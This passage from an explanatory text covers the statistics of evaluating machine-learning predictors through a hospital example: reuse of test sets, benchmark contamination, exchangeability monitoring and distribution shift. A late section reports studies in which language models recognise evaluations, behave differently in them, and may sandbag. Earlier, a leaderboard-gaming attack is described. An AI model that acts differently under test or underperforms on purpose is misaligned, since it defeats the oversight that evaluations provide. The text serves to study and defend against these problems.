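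With more data, the corresponding test splits the cases into separate batches of $n+1$, trains on $n$ cases from each, and counts the errors on the cases left over. Luo and Barber show that for right-or-wrong losses this test comes close to the theoretical limit, even though it seems very wasteful. Cross-validation reuses the same cases in many training sets, which gives a steadier estimate for well-behaved methods, but it cannot provide a much more powerful test that is valid for all methods. If the loss has no maximum, no black-box test has power greater than $\alpha$, even with unlimited data, much as in the Bahadur–Savage theorem.

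The same difficulty affects claims that one method is better than another. Even if the first is better by the widest possible margin, a valid test detects the difference with probability at most about $\alpha\,2^{N/n}$. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a tester therefore needs more than four training sets' worth of data to be nearly sure of detecting it.

A method that collapses because of a single image is contrived, and most engineers would reasonably bet against it. The theorem still shows that this bet relies on an assumption about the training program. The supplier, who can read the program, can justify that assumption better than a hospital that can only run it. The 50 ImageNet networks of D'Amour and colleagues are also reassuring, because their accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly varied. But those networks differed only in their random seeds, whereas a product updated monthly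 also gets new training data.

### Why assuming stability rarely helps

The natural assumption is that the method is stable, meaning that dropping one training case barely changes the predictor. Let $\beta$ be the average change in the loss on a new case when one training case is dropped. Luo and Barber show that for a method without random choices,

$$\mathbb{E}\big|R(A(S))-R_n(A)\big|\le 2n\beta .$$

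If $\beta$ is much smaller than $1/n$, all the predictors the method produces have nearly the same risk, so testing one of them is as good as testing the method. For example, with 20,000 training images, the formula guarantees an average difference in risk of at most 1 percentage point if dropping one image changes whether the classifier is right on at most one in 4 million new images.

If the hospital makes only the weaker assumption that dropping a training image changes the verdict on at most one new image in 10,000, which is $2/n$, the limit on power is the same as with no assumption. This is because the method that reacts to $x^*$ meets the weaker assumption, although its predictors range from excellent to useless. Dropping a given training image matters only if it is the only copy of $x^*$ in the training set, which has a probability below $1/n$.

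The hospital cannot establish stability by testing either. Kim and Barber call a method stable if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, dropping one training case changes the prediction for a new case by no more than a chosen amount. When there are only enough labelled data for one training set, the power of any valid black-box test is at most $\alpha/(1-\delta)$. With $\alpha=5$ per cent and $\delta=10$ per cent, that is 5.6 per cent. Two training runs, one with all the cases and one with a case removed, are enough to reach this limit, and further runs on resampled or simulated data cannot raise it. Knowing that the method returns only very simple predictors, such as linear ones, helps little, because the training program that chooses among them may still be arbitrarily complicated.

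Mathematicians have proved that some methods are stable by analysing the procedure itself. One example is nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases. The proven stability may not be strong enough for a test of one model to show whether the method works, so this has to be checked in each case.

### Whether data can show that a whole design is inadequate

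Suppose the monthly classifiers are disappointing, and the supplier says that no network of this design could do better. To check this claim, the hospital needs a lower bound on the risk of the best predictor in $\mathcal F$, the set of all predictors the design can represent. Testing any one member of $\mathcal F$ gives an upper bound on that risk, but a lower bound has to hold for every member. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, worked out when data alone can provide a lower bound above zero.

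If no rule in the set fits the training data perfectly, the smallest training error in the set can be used to calculate a lower bound on the risk of the best rule. That error is on average no larger than the best rule's risk, so by Markov's inequality $\alpha$ times the error is a valid lower bound with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the best fit gets 20 per cent of the training images wrong, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that every network of this design has an error rate of at least 1 per cent. Müller and colleagues also give a tighter bound for losses with a known maximum.

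For a set that can fit any $M$ cases perfectly, the probability that a valid lower bound comes out above zero is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{n^2}{2M}.$$

With 1,000 images, a set of rules that can fit 50 million, and $\alpha=5$ per cent, this is 6 per cent, however bad the best rule is. Suppose we draw $M$ cases from the real source and then sample the 1,000 images from that list, with replacement. Some rule fits the whole list perfectly, so the best possible risk for this imaginary source is zero. The sample looks different from a real one only if some case appears twice, and the probability of that is at most $n^2/(2M)$, as in the birthday problem.

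For sets that can fit more than $n$ cases but not many more than $n^2$, the answer depends on the type of rule. If a function with at most $m$ different values, such as a regression tree, predicted tumour size perfectly, at most $m$ sizes would ever occur, and a large enough sample would almost certainly contain two tumours of exactly the same size. So if sizes are measured so finely that no two of 1,000 tumours match, the hospital can rule out, at an error rate of 2.5 per cent, that any function with up to about 135,000 values is perfect, even though some of these functions fit all 1,000 tumours. But for a wide range of data sources, it can't rule out a perfect linear function of far more than 1,000 features.

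Networks that can memorise random labels can fit at least as many cases as they were trained on, and probably often many more. The supplier may be right that the design has reached its limit, but with such a network the hospital may be unable to confirm this from its images.

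## Whether repeated use of the same test data undermines the result

To spare its pathologists more labelling, the hospital might test every monthly classifier on the same 1,000 labelled images. The first test is valid, and so are the later ones if the supplier never sees the images or the scores, because then the test can't have influenced the new classifiers. The later tests can lose their validity if the hospital reports each score and the supplier uses it to improve the next version.

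### Why the predictor must not depend on the test set

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the supplier fixed the classifier before the hospital drew the test images. If the supplier used test scores to choose the classifier, its average loss on those images can be well below its risk.

Testing many classifiers does little harm by itself. If the supplier fixes $k$ classifiers in advance and the hospital tests them all on the same $n$ images, the earlier bound for a finite set of rules covers all of them. With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the margin in either direction is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier and only 2.3 for 1,000.

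That bound requires a list of $k$ classifiers that does not depend on the test images. If the supplier designs the tenth classifier after seeing the first nine scores, the list depends on the images through those scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, that the error can then grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 images, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.32, so the possible error is on the order of 30 percentage points. This is only an order of magnitude because their theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality.

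### A high score without skill

Blum and Hardt's proof uses an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a contestant has to label 10,000 test images as cancerous or benign. She submits 1,000 lists of labels made by tossing coins, and the organiser tells her each list's score. The best list will be right on about 51.6 per cent of the images, by luck. She then keeps the 500 or so lists that scored at least 50 per cent and gives each image its most common label among them.

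The lists she keeps score 50.4 per cent on average, so each is slightly more likely than not to have the true label for any image. A majority vote of 500 such lists is right on about 57 per cent of the images. If she reverses the low-scoring lists and adds them to the vote instead of discarding them, she reaches about 60 per cent. She would still be guessing on new images. She could get every test label right with 10,001 submissions by changing one label at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls.

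An honest analyst can make the same mistake by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who has 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 features. The features and labels were random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst picked features that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation the test set confirmed, and combined the strongest 500 in a simple vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63 per cent on both sets but about 50 per cent on fresh data. Its test score was too high because the analyst had used the same test set to choose the features and to judge the classifier.

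### Limiting what the scores reveal

Computer scientists call the study of such problems adaptive data analysis. It began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which addresses how to answer a long series of questions about a dataset when each question may depend on the earlier answers.

One solution is to count every classifier the supplier might submit. Suppose the hospital tells the supplier only whether each of ten successive versions passed or failed. Each new version can then depend on the test images only through the earlier verdicts, so the supplier could submit at most 1,023 different classifiers across all possible sequences of verdicts. The bound for a fixed list covers all of them, and with 1,000 images the margin is 7.3 points, compared with 4.3 for a single classifier. If the hospital stops at the first pass, only ten classifiers are possible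 and the margin is 5.5 points.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies this idea to the public ranking of a competition. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 5 points. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than the step, the organiser reports its score, rounded to a multiple of the step, and otherwise repeats the previous best score. With a 5-point step, the reported score can change only about 20 times, however many submissions there are, so there are relatively few possible histories of reported scores. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, the error in the best score is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

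The guarantee is loose. For 10,000 test cases, the bound is about 16 points after 1,000 submissions, though it rises only to about 19 after a million. The Ladder did much better than this bound in a simulation of the coin-tossing attack, where its error was no larger than luck would explain for the best random list. However, contestants learn nothing about a submission that fails to improve on their best.

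Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, gives more information and protects the test set with random noise. The analyst can use the training set freely but can put questions to the test set only through a program:

1. She submits a question, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. The program computes the answer on the training set and on the test set and compares the two.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the program has added noise, it returns the training answer.
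4. If they differ by more, she has overfitted the training set. The program returns the test answer with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The proof relies on differential privacy, a property developed to protect personal records. It means that changing any one test case barely alters the probabilities of the program's answers. The analyst therefore cannot learn enough about individual test cases to fit a classifier to them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

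The proof's constants are too large for most uses. It requires about 1.7 million test cases per unit of the budget to answer 1,000 questions to within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their simulation than the proof requires. Thresholdout still prevented the false 63 per cent accuracy, and the accuracy it reported was within about 4 points of the truth.

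### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Researchers have reused some test sets for years without any of these protections. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had distorted results on two of the most popular image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They collected 10,000 new test images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the same sources as the originals, and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then used both the old and new images to test models from about a decade of research.

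| Test and model | Accuracy on the old images | Accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, an older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a difference of only about one point. The better models generally lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If reuse were the main cause of the drop, the newer models should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them against the old images for the longest.

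Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They had asked paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, and the models' accuracy depended heavily on how many workers had picked each image. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test when tested on the most frequently picked images, and about 12 points lower on the set the researchers had tried to match to the original, even though every image in both sets was correctly labeled.

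In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in the matching that supports this conclusion. Only about ten workers judged each new image, so some poor images got high ratings by luck, and the new pool contained more poor images than the original collection. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Some of that remainder could be due to reuse. Recht and colleagues had pointed out that their results could not rule out a drop from reuse that was about equal for all models.

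Competitions on the website Kaggle offer a cleaner comparison, because the organisers usually split each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores only after it ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In a speech-recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test cases, the best submissions did slightly better on the private part than on the public part, even though the worst-case theory would allow the public scores to be meaningless.

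In another of the largest competitions, the public scores of the best submissions were about 1 point too high. Most of the competitions with large gaps had very small test sets or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse. They found more small gaps than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too slight to change the competitions' overall conclusions.

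Two things may explain why the worst case is so rare. Analysts often use the score only to check whether a new model beats their last one, which, as Blum and Hardt note, resembles the Ladder. Models trained on the same data also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes it harder to pick one that scores well by luck. Automated tuning removes some of this protection, since a program can try many settings and keep whichever scores best. Even so, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from reusing the validation data in about 60 per cent of tuning runs. These findings are reassuring about ordinary practice, but a supplier could still inflate his score deliberately.

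### Test questions in the training data

A more serious problem today is contamination, in which the test questions themselves enter the training data. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and many tests are on the web. A single training run can then bias the result more than reporting thousands of scores would. If a model has memorised the answers to 28 per cent of a test and can answer 60 per cent of the remaining questions, it will score 71 per cent.

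SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows how this can happen. It consists of 500 problems from 12 public software projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes hidden checks. OpenAI, which had helped create the test, stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

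OpenAI used a language model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns for each problem. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. In one case, an OpenAI model had to add an option whose name the hidden checks required but the description didn't include. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from the project's release notes.

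The audit also examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks or descriptions that made them very hard or impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved none of these but every other problem in the full test would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent. Near that limit, a model that has memorised the original corrections has an advantage over one that is only good at programming.

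OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised the scores, and its examples came from a search for the worst cases. But it had other reasons besides contamination for judging the test no longer useful. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, also labels the test as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Scores on its public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test too.

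Finding test questions in training data is easier than measuring their effect on scores. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large collection of web text used for training and found 27.7 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found contamination in 13.8 per cent of a sample of 513 MMLU questions. When it tested six models on reworded versions of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 7 points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. Some of that fall may be because indirect wording makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen it.

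Newly written questions give a more direct test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned about 1,200 arithmetic problems to match a popular set of school problems. Some models did up to 8 points worse on the new ones, but the leading models did about equally well on both. The new problems may differ in difficulty from the old ones, as the new ImageNet images did, but that alone would not easily explain why only some models did worse.

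Comparing accuracy on older and newer questions can also miss contamination if the questions are too different from the text that the models have seen. *Test of Time* (2025) tested models on questions based on scientific papers from before and after the models' training data ended. The models did no worse on the later papers when a language model had turned the papers into questions that took several steps to answer. When the questions asked for missing words in the papers' abstracts, accuracy mostly fell after the cut-off.

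*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that the same contamination can affect models differently, and that it may inflate scores without changing how the models rank. A ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but the hospital also needs to know how often the model it chooses will be wrong.

### Practices that restore the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to stop changing the predictor and then test it on cases that were not used to train or select it. Kaggle's private scores meet this condition if the organiser uses them only once. The hospital could label a large random sample of images, use part of it for monthly feedback and keep the rest to test the final classifier. The ordinary bound would then apply to that final test, whatever the supplier did with the earlier scores.

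If new labels are too expensive, the hospital can fix the list of candidates in advance or limit the feedback from the test data, and use the wider margins that either choice requires. Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop the coin-tossing attack.

Test developers can write questions after a language model's training has ended and keep them private. Password-protecting the questions or marking their pages for exclusion from training reduces the risk that a model was trained on them, but does not rule it out. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) proposes private tests built from recent scientific papers. One task is to put four shuffled parts of a passage back in order. Each test has an expiry date, after which it moves to the public collection.

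Even a private test question may not stay private once someone has used it. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives the questions and could train the next version on them. The hospital faces the same risk if its classifier sends each test image to the supplier.

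## Whether anyone can check that future cases will resemble past ones

A test on fresh, private images protects the hospital from an inflated score, but the error rate it gives applies only to images from the same source. The staff may want to check whether the images they already have were exchangeable with one another, whether the images now arriving still match them, and whether next year's images will too. They can test the first two but not the third, because a change that begins tomorrow doesn't show up in today's data.

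Even for existing data, a test can give strong evidence against exchangeability but can never establish it. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sequence of coin tosses in which the first coin has a different bias from the rest. The sequence is not exchangeable, but nobody could reliably tell, because the first coin is tossed only once. There are also too many ways to violate exchangeability for one test to detect them all.

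Some violations of exchangeability are easy to find. Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, applied a standard test to a well-known collection of handwritten digits in its original order. If the digits had been exchangeable, a result as extreme as his would have had a probability below one in ten billion. The data must be tested in their original order because randomly shuffled data are always exchangeable, so a hospital that shuffled its images first could not detect a violation.

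### Betting against exchangeability

Suppose the hospital tests for a change every week and accepts a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. If the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is about 65 per cent. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by treating the test as a gamble in which someone bets, case by case, that the data are not exchangeable. The hospital could use one to monitor its second black box, which estimates the diameter of a tumour.

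1. Give each image a score by a rule fixed in advance, such as the absolute error of the estimate in millimetres.
2. When the true size for the $n$-th image arrives, compare its score $s_n$ with all the scores so far, including its own, and compute the conformal p-value
$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i\le n: s_i<s_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i\le n: s_i=s_n\}}{n},$$
where $\theta_n$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.
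3. Before seeing $p_n$, choose a bet, which is a function $f_n$ that is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.
4. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by $f_n(p_n)$ after each image.

If the images are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, as in split conformal prediction, and the random number spreads the p-value evenly within its step. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, for any black box and any distribution of its errors. Every bet is therefore fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. Wealth that changes only through fair bets is called a martingale.

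The table follows a gambler who suspects the errors are growing and always bets on large p-values, using $f(p)=\tfrac12+p$. For simplicity, every random number is set to 0.5.

| Image | Error (mm) | Rank among errors so far | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3 of 3 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
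| 4 | 2.9 | 4 of 4 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.93 |

A wealth of 1.93 is no reason for alarm. If each later error were again the largest so far, her wealth would pass 100 at the sixteenth image.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 how unlikely that is if the data are exchangeable. For any threshold $c>1$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wealth ever reaches } c)\le \frac1c .$$

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as she has 100. If she had more than a 1 per cent chance of ever getting there, her expected wealth on stopping would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The hospital can therefore check her wealth after every image, indefinitely, and raise an alarm if it reaches 100, with at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false one.

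*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on predictors of wine quality trained on white wines. The gambler splits her money between betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and moves a little of it between the three after each case. She saw 1,000 more white wines and then 1,000 red ones. With one common type of predictor, her wealth passed 100 after a median of 70 red wines when the score was the signed error, and after 222 when it was the absolute error. With another type of predictor and the absolute error, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm over the 1,000 red wines. A hospital could therefore get no alarm even though its cases have changed, because it chose an insensitive score.

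The choice of bets has a similar effect. If a change leaves only very small and very large p-values, in equal numbers, a gambler who always uses $f(p)=\tfrac12+p$ loses money, because factors near 0.5 and 1.5 multiply to about 0.75. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) adds curved betting functions that can profit from such changes in the spread of the p-values.

A late change is harder to detect because the gambler's wealth tends to dwindle during a long stable period, and she may need many cases to win it back. A standard remedy, called CUSUM, is to raise the alarm when her wealth reaches some multiple $c$ of its lowest earlier value. A false alarm will then probably come eventually, although the average wait for one is at least $c$ cases.

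Even a prompt alarm comes after the change has begun to cause harm. If the hospital's pathologists check one image in ten and it takes 70 checked images to trigger the alarm, the black box will have assessed about 700 patients since the change.

### Why the gambler sees only ranks

Ramdas and colleagues proved, for sequences of zeros and ones, that a gambler who bets on the outcomes themselves can never make money if her game has to be fair under every exchangeable distribution. This is a reason to reduce each case to a rank, even though doing so may seem wasteful.

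Suppose she bets on whether the tissue classifier will mislabel the next image. Her wealth will be multiplied by $a$ if it does and by $b$ if it does not. Independent errors at any rate $p$ are exchangeable, so the bet must give her no expected profit at any rate:

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b\le 1\qquad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

When $p$ is close to 1, this requires $a\le1$, and when $p$ is close to 0, it requires $b\le1$. Her wealth can therefore never rise, whatever the data, so the test has no power. Conformal p-values avoid this problem because they have the same distribution at every error rate.

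The test in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023) discards less information. A gambler sees the outcomes two at a time, at first without their order. If the system got one image in a pair right and the other wrong, exchangeability makes the two orders equally likely at any error rate, so she can bet on the order at even odds.

Suppose a bad batch of stain makes errors cluster, so that the system errs half the time after an error but only 2 per cent of the time after a correct answer. If the image before a pair was an error, the pair is "error, correct" with probability $0.5\times0.5$ and "correct, error" with probability $0.5\times0.02$, so the error comes first in about 96 per cent of pairs with one error and one correct answer. A gambler who has learned this from earlier images can nearly double her money each time she is right. Saha and Ramdas prove that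 her wealth grows exponentially in the long run if each outcome depends in this way on the one before.

No method can tell from one sequence whether the data are i.i.d. or merely exchangeable, because by de Finetti's theorem an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones. Suppose each hospital's classifier has an error rate of either 2 or 10 per cent, with equal probability. The errors at any one hospital are independent and occur at a single rate, just as they would if every hospital had that rate. Not knowing whether the rate varies between hospitals does not affect a hospital's predictions about its own patients, but only data from other hospitals could show how much it varies.

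### When the outcomes are missing

All these tests of the predictor's errors require true outcomes, which may arrive late or never. A hospital has the images immediately, so it might hope to rely on them alone.

Suppose next year's images have arrived, but no pathologist has diagnosed them. If they have the labels that last year's images would lead us to expect, the classifier's error rate is 3 per cent. If the same images all have the opposite labels, it is 97 per cent. Any estimate based only on the new images and last year's data would be the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 47 percentage points in one of them.

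Less extreme changes of this kind can easily happen. If pathologists reclassify a borderline growth from cancerous to benign, the classifier's answers for that growth become wrong even though the images haven't changed.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, considered an analyst with perfect knowledge of the old inputs and labels and of the new inputs. They proved that she can work out the accuracy of every possible classifier on the new cases only if her assumptions allow just one relation between the new inputs and their labels.

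To see why, let $q_1(y\mid x)$ and $q_2(y\mid x)$ be two relations that both fit what she knows. Take the classifier that gives each input the label for which $q_1$ exceeds $q_2$ by the most. The difference between its accuracies under the two relations is

$$\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max_y\big(q_1(y\mid X)-q_2(y\mid X)\big)\Big].$$

For each input, the differences between $q_1$ and $q_2$ sum to zero over the labels, so the largest one is positive wherever the relations differ. This classifier therefore has two possible accuracies, and no one can tell from the data which is correct.

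Analysts commonly assume one of two kinds of change. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Under *label shift*, the labels become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Garg and colleagues show that the same data can give different error rates under the two assumptions.

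Suppose a hospital uses a simple classifier that answers "cancerous" whenever the nuclei in an image are crowded. Last year 20 per cent of the images showed cancer, and crowded nuclei appeared in 90 per cent of the cancerous images and 10 per cent of the benign ones. The classifier's error rate was therefore 10 per cent, and 26 per cent of all images had crowded nuclei. This year 42 per cent have them. If cancer has become more common but looks the same, the error rate is still 10 per cent. If crowded nuclei have become more common but are as likely as before to mean cancer, the error rate is 14.5 per cent, because about 31 per cent of images with crowded nuclei are benign and the classifier gets them wrong. The hospital can't tell which error rate is right without diagnoses for some of this year's images or knowledge of why the images changed.

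An estimate can still be useful if its assumption roughly holds. Garg and colleagues' own method uses the classifier's confidence in each answer. The classifier got 3 per cent of the old test images wrong, so the method finds the confidence level below which 3 per cent of those images fall. If 8 per cent of the new images fall below the same level, it predicts an error rate of 8 per cent. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text collections. In the world of reversed labels, though, it would still predict 3 per cent.

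It is also a mistake to treat every change in the inputs as harmful. In the wine experiment, the score that raised the alarm fastest, after a median of 29 red wines, ignored quality and measured only each wine's distance from the nearest training example. Such an alarm does not measure how much accuracy has fallen. In a study of prediction-set coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic, shift detectors did not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

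### Forecasts that change the outcomes

So far, the images and diagnoses have not depended on the predictor. But people act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the study of this problem *performative prediction*. If $D(f)$ is the distribution of cases once people use the predictor $f$, the risk that matters is $R_{D(f)}(f)$. A test on records from before people used $f$ estimates its risk under a different distribution.

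Suppose 40 per cent of growths of a certain kind become cancerous if doctors leave them alone. A model trained on old records correctly forecasts 40 per cent. Doctors who see the forecast remove many of the growths, and only 20 per cent of the patients develop cancer. The forecast now looks twice as high as it should have been, although it was right about what would have happened if doctors had not seen it.

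Retraining on the new records does not always solve the problem. Suppose that a forecast of $p$ leads to a cancer rate of $0.4-0.5p$, because doctors remove more growths when the forecast is higher. The retrained model forecasts 20 per cent, doctors remove fewer growths, and the rate rises to 30 per cent. Further rounds give 25 per cent, then 27.5, and settle at about 26.7 per cent, where the forecast matches the outcome it produces. If doctors react so strongly that the rate is $0.4-1.5p$, or zero where that is negative, the forecasts never settle and alternate between 40 per cent and zero. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data distribution shifts little enough when the model changes and the loss function meets certain conditions.

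An accurate forecast is not always the best one for patients. In the version that settles at 26.7 per cent, a forecast of 80 per cent would be badly wrong, but it would lead doctors to perform many more operations and prevent every cancer. To find out what happens without the forecasts, the hospital would have to withhold them for some randomly chosen patients, if that is safe.

### Learners that monitor themselves

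Some predictors keep learning while in use. Monitoring such a predictor with the same errors it learns from can invalidate the monitor's guarantee. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Premise Is the Problem*, using a small learner that corrects the forecasts of large time-series models. At every time step, the system forecasts the next 96 values.

The outcomes for two successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, so one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. The scores are therefore not exchangeable, even if the source has not changed. Han and colleagues simulated this with a forecaster that was correct from the start and a betting test that raised an alarm when the gambler's wealth reached 20. Ville's inequality would allow about 3 false alarms in 60 runs. There were 2 or 3 when every forecast had its own fresh outcomes, and 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Scoring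 only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee for this forecaster, but Han and colleagues have not proved that it does so for one that is still learning.

On real records of weather, traffic and electricity, the monitor raised alarms in all 135 runs without added faults. The learner was not the only cause, because the errors of the uncorrected models also set off alarms. Such records have daily and weekly patterns, so they are not exchangeable to begin with. The response to an alarm could also do harm. In one set of 450 runs, where the response included resetting the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty, the forecasts went out of control in 60 runs, compared with only one without the reset.

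Learning can also hide a real change. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift, the learner adapted within 96 steps, and its errors no longer showed the shift. A detector that monitored the errors of the original, unchanging model detected the shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, but in none when it monitored the learner's errors. These results come from one main type of learner and five data series, but they give a good reason to keep an unchanged copy of a predictor running for comparison.

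### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also make test cases unrepresentative by recognising a test and behaving differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked the models to tell them apart. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. In an earlier study, the best score was 0.83 and the models guessed "test" too often, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

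A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The newest figures on unprompted recognition come from what models write in their reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The study compared six OpenAI models in a safety test, which measured whether they respected warnings, with the same models in roughly similar real programming work. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

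All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. The results seemed to depend heavily on what the models took the test to be for. They respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of the attempts in which they identified the test's purpose correctly. The rate was only 22.8 per cent when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

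The effect of recognising a test probably varies in size and direction between models and tests. Anthropic found some signs that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised tests, but this apparently had only modest effects on its behaviour. However, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also said in a 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. A model could then deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

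More realistic tests help, but OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may detect artificial environments that the current one does not. A developer can instead check a random sample of the model's real work afterwards, as the hospital could with a tenth of next year's images. The model's behaviour cannot depend on which cases the developer picks later, so the sample is representative even if the model often treats its work as a possible test. However, any harm in those cases has already happened.

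## What is lost when future cases differ from past ones

Suppose a classifier made 30 errors on 1,000 test images at one hospital, and a second hospital with a different scanner and older patients then installs it. That test alone puts no limit on the error rate at the second hospital, because the relationship between images and labels could be different there. Several theorems give a limit, but each assumes something about how the two hospitals are related. Measurements of real systems show how much accuracy or coverage can drop when such an assumption fails.

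### A bound on the error rate in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the risk in a new setting by the risk in the old one plus two further terms. Let $P$ be the distribution of cases at the first hospital, $Q$ the distribution at the second, and $\mathcal F$ the set of predictors that the training could have returned. For every $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

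$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+D+\lambda .$$

The term $D$ measures how differently the two sets of images look to predictors in $\mathcal F$. Take any two of these predictors and find how often they disagree at each hospital. $D$ is the largest difference between the two rates:

$$D=\sup_{g,h\in\mathcal F}\big|P(g(X)\ne h(X))-Q(g(X)\ne h(X))\big| .$$

The term $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that a single predictor in $\mathcal F$ can have at the two hospitals, $\min_{g}\,[R_P(g)+R_Q(g)]$. If the classifier's error rate is 3 per cent at the first hospital, $D$ is 10 percentage points, and some predictor in $\mathcal F$ has an error rate of 2 per cent at each hospital, then the classifier's error rate at the second hospital is at most $3+10+4=17$ per cent.

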